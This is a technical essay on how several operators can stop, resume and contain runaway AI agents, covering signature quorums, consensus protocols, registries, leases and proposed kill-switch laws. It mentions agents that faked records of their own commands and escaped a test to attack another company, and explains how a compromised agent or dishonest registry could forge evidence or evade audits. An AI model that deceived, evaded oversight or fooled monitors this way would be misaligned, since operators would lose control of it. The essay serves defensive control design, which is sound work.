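A threshold of three guarantees that at least one honest operator approved a stop, but that operator may have been wrong. Suppose Cloud B and the device maker want to halt the hospitals' alert agents. Cloud B hosts the shared patient records, so it can show altered ones to hospital group 2, and the device maker can supply home readings that match. Hospital group 2 sees two apparently independent sources that agree and signs in good faith. The order now has three valid signatures, and every honest node that receives it obeys.

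A competitor or an extortionist might have a reason to do this. An AI agent that had taken over two operators' keys might also want to do it, to halt the monitoring agents that could expose it. Agents could realistically forge evidence, since some agents in the July incident faked records of their own commands, though only in small tests.

The false stop is harder to lift than to cause. The two faulty operators refuse to sign the resume order, so all five honest operators have to sign, and the storm still has hospital group 1 offline. The alert agents could stay down for days, even though only one operator was deceived.

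The group can limit the damage without raising the threshold. A stop order can name one agent and one action, so deceiving an operator about the alert agents doesn't also halt the booking agents. The group can accept three signatures for a reversible hold, like the one AIRLOCK places on a task, and require five for permanent revocation. It can also require each signer to state what evidence it found on its own machines. Hospital group 2 would then have had to admit it had none, and the others could have checked before extending the stop.

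Expiry limits how long a stop obtained by deception can last. Suppose a stop lapses after four hours unless three operators sign an extension. Hospital group 2 then has four hours to discover the deception. If it declines to extend, the faulty pair has only two signatures and the alert agents restart, even though hospital group 1 is still offline. A rate limit restricts how often this can happen. If each operator may sign at most two new stops a week, and the pair deceives one honest operator at a time, every false stop uses one signature from each faulty operator. The pair can then cause at most two four-hour stops a week, or about 5% of the time, provided that each deceived operator discovers the deception before signing an extension.

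Attackers could exploit both measures. An attacker could provoke false alarms until the honest operators had used up their allowance, and then attack. Requiring four signatures for orders beyond the limit would be safer than having nodes reject them outright. Expiry is a greater worry, because when a stop lapses the agent restarts without anyone's approval. Any three of the five honest operators can extend a stop, so it lapses only if at least three of them fail to do so. A five-signature resume order also involves at least three honest operators, but those three have decided that the agent is safe, whereas operators who fail to extend a stop may just be asleep or offline. An attacker who can cut three honest operators' connections could wait for the stop to run out. Automatic expiry therefore suits services whose interruption is itself dangerous, such as the alert agents, but not the agent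 that changed patients' records.

### Orders about the issuer's own property

Many useful stops need no quorum. Cloud A may halt its own agents, and the AI laboratory may refuse queries to its own model, as Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to lock intruders out in July. An operator can also ask its partners to act on something it owns. If the request can harm only that operator, the partners can comply without checking whether the alarm is real.

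When an attacker floods one internet address with traffic, the flood can overload the whole network around it. RFC 7999, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2016, standardised a way for that network to ask neighbouring networks for help. It announces the flooded address to them with a label called BLACKHOLE, and they discard all traffic to that address before it reaches the network.

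A neighbour should accept such a request only if it has agreed to offer the service and the address lies within a block that the requesting network is entitled to announce. Without the second condition, any network could use the label to cut off somebody else's addresses. The request should also cover as few addresses as possible, usually just one. The flooded address becomes unreachable, as the attacker intended, but the rest of the network keeps working. The requesting network can lift the stop by withdrawing the announcement.

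A similar rule for AI agents would let the issuer of a credential tell every other operator to reject it. In the example, Cloud B could withdraw the credentials it issued, and the AI laboratory could withdraw its own access keys, each with one signature. The recipients would need a reliable record of who issued each credential, much as networks need a record of who may announce which addresses.

The analogy has two weak points. First, a blackhole request concerns traffic to the requester's own addresses. It would have let Hugging Face make a machine unreachable, but would not have entitled it to stop processes at OpenAI. Second, everyone else may depend on one operator's property. Cloud B issues the credentials for the shared patient records, and it could stop most of the home-care service by revoking them all with one signature. The rule is therefore safe only for property whose loss would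 mainly harm its owner. For shared services, the operators could require three signatures for a mass revocation. Honest nodes could then keep accepting the old credentials in their own systems, though they could not make Cloud B open its records.

Each operator should also keep the right to leave its own agents stopped. If a five-signature resume order permits a restart without requiring one, hospital group 2 can keep its alert agents off until its own staff are satisfied. A mistaken resume order then does less harm, because agents restart only where the operator agrees.

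### Who holds the power in law

These rules bind only operators that have accepted them. Making an unwilling operator stop is a matter for the law, which so far provides few means of doing so. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what conditions operation may resume.

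Perez argues that a single kill switch cannot govern agents, because their activity spans models, tools, cloud services, the organisations that deploy them, users and downstream systems. Ways to stop an agent include revoking its identity, withdrawing its permissions or its access to tools, and using controls in the computing hardware. In the home-care service, different operators hold these controls.

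Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent system at each point where someone can halt it. Public authorities would gain an emergency power to order infrastructure-level interruptions, which would probably reach both clouds in the example. Supervisors and independent evaluators would gain an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. Because some stops will still fail, Perez also proposes redundant channels and measures to contain and repair the harm. For the seven operators, a duty at each point is more useful than one on the model's developer alone, because agents that use a small local model can keep running without the developer.

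To support the argument, Perez analysed 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, coded by two language models, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases involving agentic systems or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked somebody with clear legal authority. The 80% figure cannot show that missed stops are more common than false ones, because a database of AI harms will contain few cases where somebody halted a harmless system.

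In 2026 the US government caused a very broad stop without any law made for the purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Whatever the directive's merits, it became a false stop for every user the government had not meant to exclude, because the enforcement point was too crude to exclude only foreign nationals.

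The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the official U.S. House of Representatives record lists as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July, would create a specific federal power to order a stop. California is considering a power of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order did not create such a power. In it, Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether state law should require an emergency shutdown mechanism that independent organisations keep testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The resulting report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown, the governor's office announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The table takes the details of the California plan from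 UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and those of the federal bill from the text published by its sponsor, Ted Lieu.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
| What they must establish first | That a "covered incident" has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
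| What happens if the company objects | The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, and the company can also go to court | The order applies at once, and the company can ask a court to suspend it |
| How the stop ends | No specific rule | Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed |
| Status | Introduced in the House, not law | Not binding, and needs legislation |

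Both designs let a stop take effect before any dispute over it is settled, much as the three-signature rule does. Neither has an equivalent of the five-signature requirement for a restart. In California, the officials who ordered a stop would also lift it, subject to the courts. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to act, and that legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

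The federal bill would leave the company in control of the switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to a developer's servers. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied, and officials would verify this by audit or inspection. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The penalty gives a dishonest operator a reason to comply, which partners' signatures cannot do.

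The bill, however, covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. In the home-care service, it would probably cover the AI laboratory, and perhaps a cloud company that resold the laboratory's model. It would almost certainly not cover the hospital groups or the device maker.

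It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied to the July incident. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction and the pursuit of goals that nobody intended, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Homeland Security could argue that another company's production machines are not a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still structured testing. A group of operators that writes its own rules should leave out this exception, because an agent that escapes from a test is as dangerous to other operators as any other runaway agent.

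Congress may choose a different approach. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that on 19 November three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The article objects that such phrases require judgement under pressure and do not specify what evidence is enough.

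Operators would still have to decide how their system handles a government order. They could program every node to obey a government key, but anyone who stole that key could stop the whole service alone. It would be safer for the government to send the order to each operator, which would stop its own machines with its own signature. The federal bill would work this way, since it covers only the company's own technology.

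A government with wider powers might instead compel operators to sign orders for the whole group. If it could compel three of the seven, it could meet the stop threshold alone, and with five it could also order a restart. Even if those operators were honest, their signatures would reflect only one government's judgement. A home-care service will usually operate within one country, so it can't avoid this by choosing members under different governments. Its rules could still require operators to mark compelled signatures, and its nodes could count all those compelled by the same government as one.

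## Whether nodes must agree before they act

Once three operators have signed a stop order, each node could halt the agent as soon as the order arrives, or wait until the operators agree on the order's place in a single sequence of all the orders they issue. Agreement takes longer and needs more operators to respond, and stopping an agent may not require it.

Consensus is agreement on a single sequence. It ensures that every honest node carries out order 17 after order 16 and before order 18. Reliable broadcast guarantees less. If one honest node accepts a message, every honest node eventually accepts it too, but different nodes may accept messages from different senders in different sequences.

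### PBFT and Bracha's broadcast with seven operators

In PBFT, every operator keeps a copy of a shared service, which here would be a register of stop and resume orders. One copy is the primary, which proposes the sequence, and the other six are backups. With seven operators, of which two may be faulty, Castro and Liskov's protocol handles a stop order from Cloud A as follows:

1. Cloud A sends the order to the primary, which gives it a sequence number and sends a "pre-prepare" message to the backups.
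2. Each backup that accepts the number sends a "prepare" message to all the other operators. An operator moves on when it holds the pre-prepare and 2f = 4 matching prepares from different backups. Counting the primary, five operators have then backed the same number for the same order.
3. The operator sends a "commit" message to the others and waits for 2f + 1 = 5 matching commits, including its own. It then carries out the order, provided it has already carried out everything with a lower number.
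4. It replies to Cloud A, which accepts the result after f + 1 = 3 identical replies, enough to include an honest one.

The prepare step stops a faulty primary from giving two orders the same number. The commit step ensures that honest operators keep an order's number even if they later replace the primary.

Suppose Cloud B is the primary and ignores the stop order. Cloud A gets no reply, so it sends the order to every operator, and each backup starts a timer. A backup whose timer runs out asks for a new primary. The next operator in the rotation takes over once it has requests from four others in addition to its own. The two faulty operators can't force a change just by asking for one, because a backup whose timer is still running joins in only after three requests. But if they hold the first two places in the rotation, and each timer runs for ten seconds, they can delay the stop by about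 20 seconds, plus the time Cloud A waited and the time messages take.

Bracha's broadcast, which dates from the 1980s, has no timers and no replacement of the sender. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2021) gives the names of its phases as send, echo and ready. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) sets out the steps, with "vote" in place of "ready". For seven operators they are:

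1. The sender sends its message to everyone.
2. Each operator echoes the first version it receives to everyone, and never echoes another.
3. An operator that receives n − f = 5 echoes of one version sends a ready message for it. An operator that receives f + 1 = 3 ready messages for a version also sends one, even if it has seen too few echoes.
4. An operator accepts a version after n − f = 5 ready messages.

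Two versions can't both get five echoes, because any two groups of five share an honest operator, and an honest operator echoes only one version. If an honest operator accepts a version, at least three of the five ready messages it received came from honest operators. Those messages eventually reach everybody, so all five honest operators send ready messages and can accept.

If the device maker sends "I support the stop" to some operators and "I oppose it" to others, neither version might get five echoes, in which case nobody accepts anything. Reliable broadcast permits this outcome. PBFT can't leave such a gap, because an operator that is missing order 17 isn't allowed to carry out order 18. PBFT has to replace the primary and, if necessary, fill the gap with an empty request. Unlike PBFT, Bracha's broadcast works however slow the network is.

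Either protocol could stall in the home-care example. The storm has cut off hospital group 1, so only four honest operators can respond. If Cloud B and the device maker stay silent, no step that needs five messages can finish. The four could still put three signatures on a stop order and halt the agent on their own machines.

### Why stop orders can arrive in any sequence

If each node keeps every valid stop order and halts every agent named in any of those orders, a new order can only add to the node's list of halted agents. Two nodes that have received the same orders will therefore halt the same agents without consulting each other.

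This is an instance of the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), which *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains. A program P is monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) for any sets of inputs S and T with S ⊆ T, which means that further input may add to the program's output but never withdraws any of it. The theorem is that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the outcome does not depend on the order in which messages arrive.

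Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the difference with two routine tasks. A deadlock is a circle of database transactions, each waiting for the next. Once two machines find such a circle by combining their partial records, no report from a third machine can undo the finding, so they can announce it at once. Garbage collection removes data that nothing refers to any more. If a machine has no record of a reference to an item, another machine may still have one, so the first must check with all the others before deleting the item.

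A node can halt an agent on its own information because one valid stop order is enough, just as one cycle of waiting processes is enough to show a deadlock. But it can't be certain by itself that an agent is free to run, because that requires establishing that no valid stop order exists on any node, much as a distributed garbage collector must establish that no node still holds a reference to an object before deleting it.

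The theorem covers message delays and order, but dishonest nodes need a further argument. Kleppmann's *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* (2022) gives one for conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), data structures whose copies accept updates independently and still end up the same. In his scheme, the honest copies converge even if faulty nodes outnumber honest ones. Bracha's broadcast needs more than two-thirds of the nodes to be honest because they vote on which of two conflicting messages to accept. A replicated set can accept both, so no vote is necessary. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein likewise show that a subclass of CRDTs converges without detecting or preventing equivocation.

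Kleppmann's scheme requires that honest nodes can reach one another without going through faulty ones, and that they pass on the updates they receive. Honest nodes must also come to the same conclusion about whether an update is valid. They will do so for stop orders if they check each order using only its text, its signatures and a fixed list of seven public keys. An order such as "halt agent 12 unless hospital group 2 has objected" would fail this last requirement, because nodes that had received an objection would reject the order and the rest would carry it out.

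Changing the list of keys causes a similar problem. Suppose the group revokes Cloud B's signing authority just as Cloud B signs another order. Some nodes receive the revocation first, and others receive the order first. *On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types (Extended Version)* (2023) describes an access-control design that puts revocations ahead of any action issued at the same time, so every node discounts Cloud B's signature. This rule is sensible for resume orders, but applying it to stop orders could cancel a halt already in force. The group would do better to leave the stop in place and lift it deliberately if it was false.

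Convergence does not make the stop orders legitimate. If three operators were faulty, honest nodes would still end up with the same orders, but some might be signed only by the faulty operators.

### When a resume order needs a sequence

A resume order cancels an earlier stop order, so it matters whether a node receives it before or after the stop. PBFT would settle this by assigning both orders sequence numbers that every node follows.

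A solution that needs less coordination is often enough. Hellerstein and Alvaro discuss Amazon's online shopping cart, which several servers track without coordination. If requests to add and delete an item reach the servers in different sequences, the servers may disagree about whether it is in the cart. A common remedy is to record additions in one set and deletions in another, never remove anything from either set, and work out the cart's contents from both. Stop and resume orders can work in the same way if each resume order names the stop it lifts. An agent stays halted as long as any stop against it lacks a matching resume order, so nodes that hold the same orders agree on whether it is halted, whichever order arrived first.

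A resume order names the stop it lifts, but nodes can't tell from it whether another stop is on its way. The five operators who sign a resume order and the three who sign a new stop may have only one operator in common, and that operator may be faulty, so the honest signers of the resume order may not know about the new stop. The new stop stays in force because the resume order doesn't name it, but the agent runs until the new stop arrives. A short mistaken restart does little harm if the agent books nurses' visits. For the agent that changed patients' records, nodes could wait an hour before acting on a resume order, which would usually give a new stop time to reach them.

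Some orders must be processed in sequence because a later one replaces an earlier one. Suppose the operators restart an agent with read-only access on Monday, give it full access on Tuesday and return it to read-only access on Wednesday. A node that processed Tuesday's order last would leave the agent with full access. PBFT prevents this, and such decisions are rare enough that its extra messages matter little. The CALM theorem doesn't settle which decisions should go through PBFT. *Complete CALM* (2026) points out that earlier results of this kind show only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, not where it is needed or what it must achieve.

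### A stop that races with an action

The strongest objection to the accumulation argument is that nodes can agree about a stop order after the agent has already done damage. Suppose the agent sends the same change to two copies of a patient's record just as the operators issue a stop. One copy receives the stop first and rejects the change, while the other makes the change before the stop arrives. Both copies now list the agent as stopped, but one of them has the wrong patient record.

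The shopping cart has the same weakness. Additions and deletions can arrive in any order, but if the checkout arrives before some of them, those updates are lost. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a remedy in which the customer's browser attaches a list of all earlier updates to the checkout message, and each server processes those updates before the checkout. An agent could likewise attach to its action a list of all the stop orders that preceded it, but a runaway agent might leave out the one that applied to it.

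According to a summary of Kleppmann and Howard's *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, copies can preserve a rule without consensus, despite Byzantine nodes, if and only if changes that each respect the rule on one copy still respect it after the copies merge. The rule "Every agent with a valid stop order is listed as stopped" meets this condition. "No agent acts after its stop order" does not, because one node can record a stop while another, which hasn't heard of it, allows an action. The breach appears only when they combine their records. *GUARDTs* (2026), which concerns access control for replicated data, cites a related result that a distributed file system can't enforce standard access rules without a single sequence of events.

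Definitions of revocation often allow some uses to succeed after access is revoked. *Auditable Shared Objects* (2025) describes a deny list, on which a group of managers records who may no longer use which resource. Once the list excludes a user, it never readmits them. But the condition for progress requires only that the number of successful uses after the revocation be finite, and it sets no time limit. Actions may succeed even after the revocation is delivered. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) found that this happened when a receiver had stored the revocation but failed to pass it on to its gateways.

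Consensus can make all honest copies agree on which of an agent's actions came before a stop order. If every change to a patient's record must go through PBFT along with the stop order, honest copies accept the changes numbered before the stop and reject those numbered after it. This does not undo the earlier changes or stop an agent from working on data it has already copied. A faulty primary could also keep numbering the agent's changes while holding back the stop. With the ten-second timers above and two faulty primaries in a row, an agent making ten changes a second could make about 200 more. Honest copies that halted the agent as soon as they received a three-signature order would have rejected most of them.

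For most actions, the service that carries them out should check its own list of stop orders each time and obey a new order immediately. Stronger checks make sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a record. Before allowing one, a gateway could require fresh signed statements from five operators that they hold no stop order against the agent. Once five operators have received a stop, any five the gateway asks will include at least one honest operator that has received it and will report it. This takes one exchange of messages and needs no agreed sequence. If three operators do not respond, the deletion has to wait, but a delay is safer than a wrongful deletion. A stop that arrives after the statements are signed can still be too late, so the statements should expire within seconds.

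### Logs that expose equivocation

A node that acts without consensus may act on a lie that other nodes have not received. Operators can catch such lies afterwards with shared logs. Each operator numbers and signs its statements, and the others compare what they have received. If the device maker signs two different statements numbered 41, the pair is proof of equivocation that any third party can check.

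Nodes that compare only the numbers of their updates can wrongly conclude that they hold the same data. In Kleppmann's example, a faulty node sends different updates with the same number to two honest nodes, and each then reports that it has received everything up to number 1. His scheme identifies each update by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly make two different updates share. Each update also contains the hashes of the ones it follows, so the hashes of the latest updates depend on everything before them, and two nodes need to compare only those. With up to three latest updates, this takes less than 100 bytes, however long the history. If the hashes differ, the nodes trace back to where their histories diverge and exchange the missing updates.

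CTng, a proposed redesign of the public logs that record web certificates, applies a similar comparison to certificates and their revocations. Monitors exchange the signed statements they have received, so that a log or certificate issuer can't show different versions to different people without being noticed. CTng doesn't rely on any single log or issuer, but it assumes a limit on the number of corrupt monitors.

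Evidence of this kind requires digital signatures. Castro and Liskov's implementation of PBFT instead authenticates most messages with codes based on a secret that two nodes share, because these codes are about a thousand times faster to compute than signatures. But such a code can't prove to a third party who sent a message, since either node could have produced it.

Honest nodes also can't detect equivocation from a log until they compare their copies. Hospital group 1 is offline, so the device maker's contradiction may stay hidden until the storm has passed. Cloud B has told everyone the same lie, that it revoked the agent's credentials. Its log is consistent, so the other operators would have to test the credentials to discover that they still work.

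### Consensus among AI models

The protocols described so far coordinate operators after someone has raised an alarm. In deVadoss and Artzt's proposal, parallel AI modules vote before the system acts. Each module receives the same input and proposes an action, and a voting component or a protocol such as PBFT selects one. In the PBFT version, a leader module proposes an output and the others check it. If the proposal fails, they choose a new leader. A supervisor can restart a module that the others repeatedly outvote.

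DeVadoss and Artzt's main precedent is the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and voted out any that disagreed, and a fifth carried independently written software in case all four shared a fault. Tolerating one faulty module requires running four, which they acknowledge may be too expensive for very large models or too slow for decisions that must be made in milliseconds.

Their self-driving car example is worrying for containment. Four of five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth misclassifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. This is the right result only because the example assumes the fifth module is wrong. If that module had the only sensor able to detect a pedestrian, the same voting rule would override a correct alarm.

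deVadoss and Artzt recognise this trade-off and suggest adjusting the threshold for different actions. They also argue that requiring a quorum is conservative, because the system acts only when enough modules agree. But that is true only if the quorum controls the dangerous action. With five modules and one possible fault, the car could require four votes to continue and brake on any two. A single faulty module could then neither stop the car nor keep it moving against the other four, and two correct warnings would be enough.

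In the proposed five-module system, an action could go ahead with three or four approvals. Three approvals are too few, because two groups of three may share only one module, and if that module is faulty, each group could approve a different action. Requiring four approvals avoids this problem.

deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments, so it remains untested whether models from different vendors make independent mistakes, how often correct models disagree, and how long agreement would take. Castro and Liskov's protocol requires every copy to produce the same result from the same input, which language models often don't. deVadoss and Artzt suggest comparing simpler outputs, such as a command from a fixed list. That could work for "brake" or "halt this agent", but it is unclear how modules would vote on a long plan in which only one step is dangerous.

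### SAGA and a dishonest registry

SAGA gives a more concrete example of the drawbacks of requiring agreement. Before one agent can contact another, SAGA's central registry, the Provider, checks the second agent's policy and, if it allows the contact, gives the first agent a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. An owner can revoke an agent at the Provider, but an agent that already holds a token can presumably use it until it expires.

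Such a registry is usually made reliable by keeping several copies that tolerate crashes, but this gives no protection if a copy returns false information. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks from compromised parts of the Provider. Some blocked legitimate users or exposed private data, and others let agents make contacts that their owners had forbidden. In the attack most relevant to containment, the Provider falsely acknowledged a revocation, so others might still be able to find an agent that its owner believed was revoked.

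Laws and colleagues designed four defences. The throughput figures compare each with a crash-tolerant version of SAGA on the most common requests.

| Version | What it relies on | What happens if part of the Provider ignores a revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated (SAGA-BFT) | Fewer than a third of the copies of each component are faulty | Honest copies apply the revocation anyway | About 1% of baseline throughput |
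| Monitored (SAGA-MON) | The cloud operator has records that the Provider can't falsify | The monitor notices after a short delay | About 95% of baseline throughput |
| Audited (SAGA-AUD) | The Provider can't tell auditors from ordinary users | An auditor may notice, after a delay that depends on chance | About 85% of baseline throughput |
| Hybrid (SAGA-HYB) | The replicated version's conditions for sensitive agents, and the monitored version's for the rest | Prevention for sensitive agents, detection for the rest | About twice the baseline latency on average |

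The monitor compares a record of the requests and responses between the Provider and its users with a record of changes in the database. Each successful request should produce exactly the right change within a short window. If a revocation gets a success message but no change follows within the window, the monitor raises an alarm. A longer window gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Laws and colleagues model the delay between the two records statistically and choose a window that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. With a window of 100 milliseconds, the monitor detected every attack in their test.

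That result assumes an honest cloud operator. In the home-care example, Cloud B runs both the credential registry and the machines that host it, so its monitor could report whatever Cloud B wanted. Another operator could run the monitor, but the monitor would still need records that Cloud B couldn't alter.

Agents' owners can audit the Provider without the cloud operator's help by sending it requests whose correct answers they already know. In one test, they register an agent, revoke it and then try to reach it. In another, they try to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse. The other two tests check that the Provider blocks a forbidden contact and allows a permitted one.

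The expected time to detect a dishonest Provider is

E[T] = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

where δ is the time between rounds of tests, m is the number of tests in a round, α is the probability that the Provider misbehaves on a given request, and q is the probability that a test notices when it does. A single test catches the Provider with probability αq, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − αq)^m, assuming they are independent. The rest of the time, the round catches it. Dividing 1 by the probability of success in a round gives the expected number of rounds, and multiplying by δ turns this into time.

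In the experiment, rounds were 15 seconds apart and the Provider misbehaved on 30% of requests. The attacks could affect only three of the four tests, and each of those three was certain to detect misbehavior on its request. The formula therefore gives an expected detection time of 15 / (1 − 0.7³), or about 23 seconds. The number of detections over a minute matched the theory. If the Provider misbehaved on only 1% of requests, the expected time would rise to about eight minutes, and at 0.1% to about 83 minutes.

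The formula also assumes that the Provider misbehaves at random, which is a more serious problem for containment. In Laws and colleagues' test, the attacks hit all users and agents indiscriminately. A Provider protecting one runaway agent could treat every other request correctly, including all the auditors' tests. α would then be zero for those tests, and auditing would never catch the Provider. The agent's owner could try to reach it from an account that the Provider doesn't connect with the owner, but the Provider could turn the unfamiliar account away and still put an accomplice through.

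The hybrid divides the registry into parts, each responsible for some of the users and agents. Agents with access to sensitive data go into fully replicated parts and the others into monitored ones. Dividing the registry also limits the damage from one compromised part to that part's share of the data. For two agents in Europe and Asia, Laws and colleagues estimate that the registry adds about 0.32 seconds in the baseline version, 2.45 seconds in the fully replicated version, and 0.63 seconds in a hybrid with one replicated part in ten. But the hybrid's figure, twice the baseline latency, is an average. It is low because nine parts out of ten aren't fully replicated, and an agent in the replicated part still faces the longer delay.

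A delay of 2.45 seconds is small compared with the language models' thinking time in the same three tasks, which ranged from about 8 to 34 seconds. The loss of throughput is a bigger obstacle for a registry that must approve every new contact among many thousands of agents.

These figures come from a narrow test. Laws and colleagues ran the copies on one 16-core machine as containers, which are isolated programs that share an operating system. In most tests the system could tolerate one faulty copy, although throughput fell only slightly further when they used seven copies to tolerate two. In the throughput tests they replicated only the database, reasoning that it accounts for most of the overhead. They did not replicate the controller, which makes the access decisions. Their estimates for agents on different continents assume that all copies of the database are on one local network. Seven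 operators who distrust one another would keep their copies at separate sites, so each round of agreement would take longer.

Dividing the registry by type of request might involve less overhead than the hybrid. One-time keys and limits on the number of contacts need agreement, because two copies that each granted the last permitted contact would together exceed the limit. Revocations only accumulate, so they don't need agreement. An owner could sign a revocation and send it directly to every operator, and each operator could refuse the agent as soon as one copy arrived, even if the registry had discarded the original request. Laws and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Their hybrid separates sensitive agents from ordinary ones, but it sends every kind of request about a sensitive agent through the same high-overhead protocol.

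## How a stop reaches a node that is offline

The storm that cut off hospital group 1 also blocks every stop order sent to it, and resending the order doesn't help until somebody repairs the line. A dishonest operator can also block the order, which is why *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips that enforce rules on their own use, rejects using stop signals as a remote off switch.

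A lease lets operators stop an agent on an offline node without sending it a message. The agent may run only until a set time, and the operators stop it by no longer renewing its permission. Without a lease, the agent runs until it receives an order to stop.

### From issue to expiry

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a working lease system for agents that launch jobs on supercomputers. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that develops the system. A supervisor program runs beside each agent, and a group of coordinator machines grants the leases.

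1. **Issue.** The supervisor sends the coordinators a heartbeat, a signed message reporting that the node's security device has detected no tampering. If a quorum of coordinators agrees, they record a lease.
2. **Renewal.** The supervisor keeps sending heartbeats, typically one a second, each with a higher number than the last. One heartbeat can earn only one lease, so an attacker gains nothing by replaying an old one.
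3. **Missed renewal.** If no new lease arrives, the agent keeps working while the old one runs down. The supervisor now sends its heartbeats to every coordinator it can reach, in case one of them is discarding them.
4. **Expiry.** The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second and pauses the agent once it lapses. If a new lease arrives, the agent resumes where it left off.

The supervisor uses its own clock to time the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin. The coordinators grant the lease after that moment, so the node gives up its permission before the lease expires on any coordinator's clock.

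In one test, 16 agents held 10-second leases when Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, leaving too few to grant new leases. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later and resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted. An earlier version had paused the agents but not the simulations they had launched, so the supervisor now pauses everything an agent has started on its machine. The whole test ran on one computer, so it gives little evidence of how the system would behave over a slow or unreliable network.

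### The longest exposure

Suppose the operators stop renewing an agent's lease. In the worst case the node received a renewal a moment earlier and has almost the full lease left. Its clock may also run slow, and actions that it released just before expiry may take time to finish. The longest exposure is therefore

E = R + ε + A

where R is the remaining lease, ε the clock error and A the time needed to finish released actions. R can't exceed the full length of the lease. With a 60-second lease, a clock error of one second and actions that take up to five seconds, the agent can have effects for up to 66 seconds. The time operators need to notice the problem and agree to stop renewing comes on top.

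The effect of a clock error depends on how the lease defines its end. If the lease ends at a set time of day, a node whose clock is an hour slow keeps it an hour too long. If the lease lasts for a set duration and the node counts elapsed seconds, only the clock's drift matters. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, puts the drift of an ordinary quartz clock at about 1.7 seconds a day, which would lengthen a 60-second lease by roughly a thousandth of a second. A node that loses count when it restarts should treat its lease as expired.

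Released actions, such as payments or queued jobs, can take hours to go through, much longer than the lease itself. The service that carries out an action can catch some revocations made in the meantime by checking the permission again just before it acts. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent submits a $50,000 trade to a blockchain, which holds it for 64 blocks before carrying it out. The agent's owner revokes its trading rights 5 blocks after the submission, and the revocation becomes final 20 blocks later, at block 25. The check at block 64 finds the revocation and cancels the trade. If the owner had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final only at block 70, and the trade might have gone through first.

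Seconds are also a poor measure of the harm a fast agent can do. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates an agent that makes 100 calls to a customer database per tick of a simulated clock. With a lease of 60 ticks, the agent could make 6,000 calls after losing its authorisation. The paper also simulates permissions that run out after 50 operations. A permission that ends after 60 seconds or 50 operations, whichever comes first, would limit both fast and slow agents.

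### Renewing 100,000 leases

If each home device renews its lease once per lease period, the load on the renewal service is the number of devices divided by the lease length. The exposures below do not include clock error or unfinished actions.

| Lease | Renewals per second for 100,000 devices | Longest exposure | Changes that an agent could make at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1,667 | 1 minute | 600 |
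| 10 minutes | 167 | 10 minutes | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 28 | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| 24 hours | 1.2 | 1 day | 864,000 |

A device that renews at the last second has no time to retry if the renewal fails. Renewing halfway through the lease doubles the load, to 3,333 renewals a second for the 60-second lease, but guarantees that a healthy device can survive a 30-second outage. Longer leases let healthy devices survive longer outages, but they give a runaway agent the same extra time.

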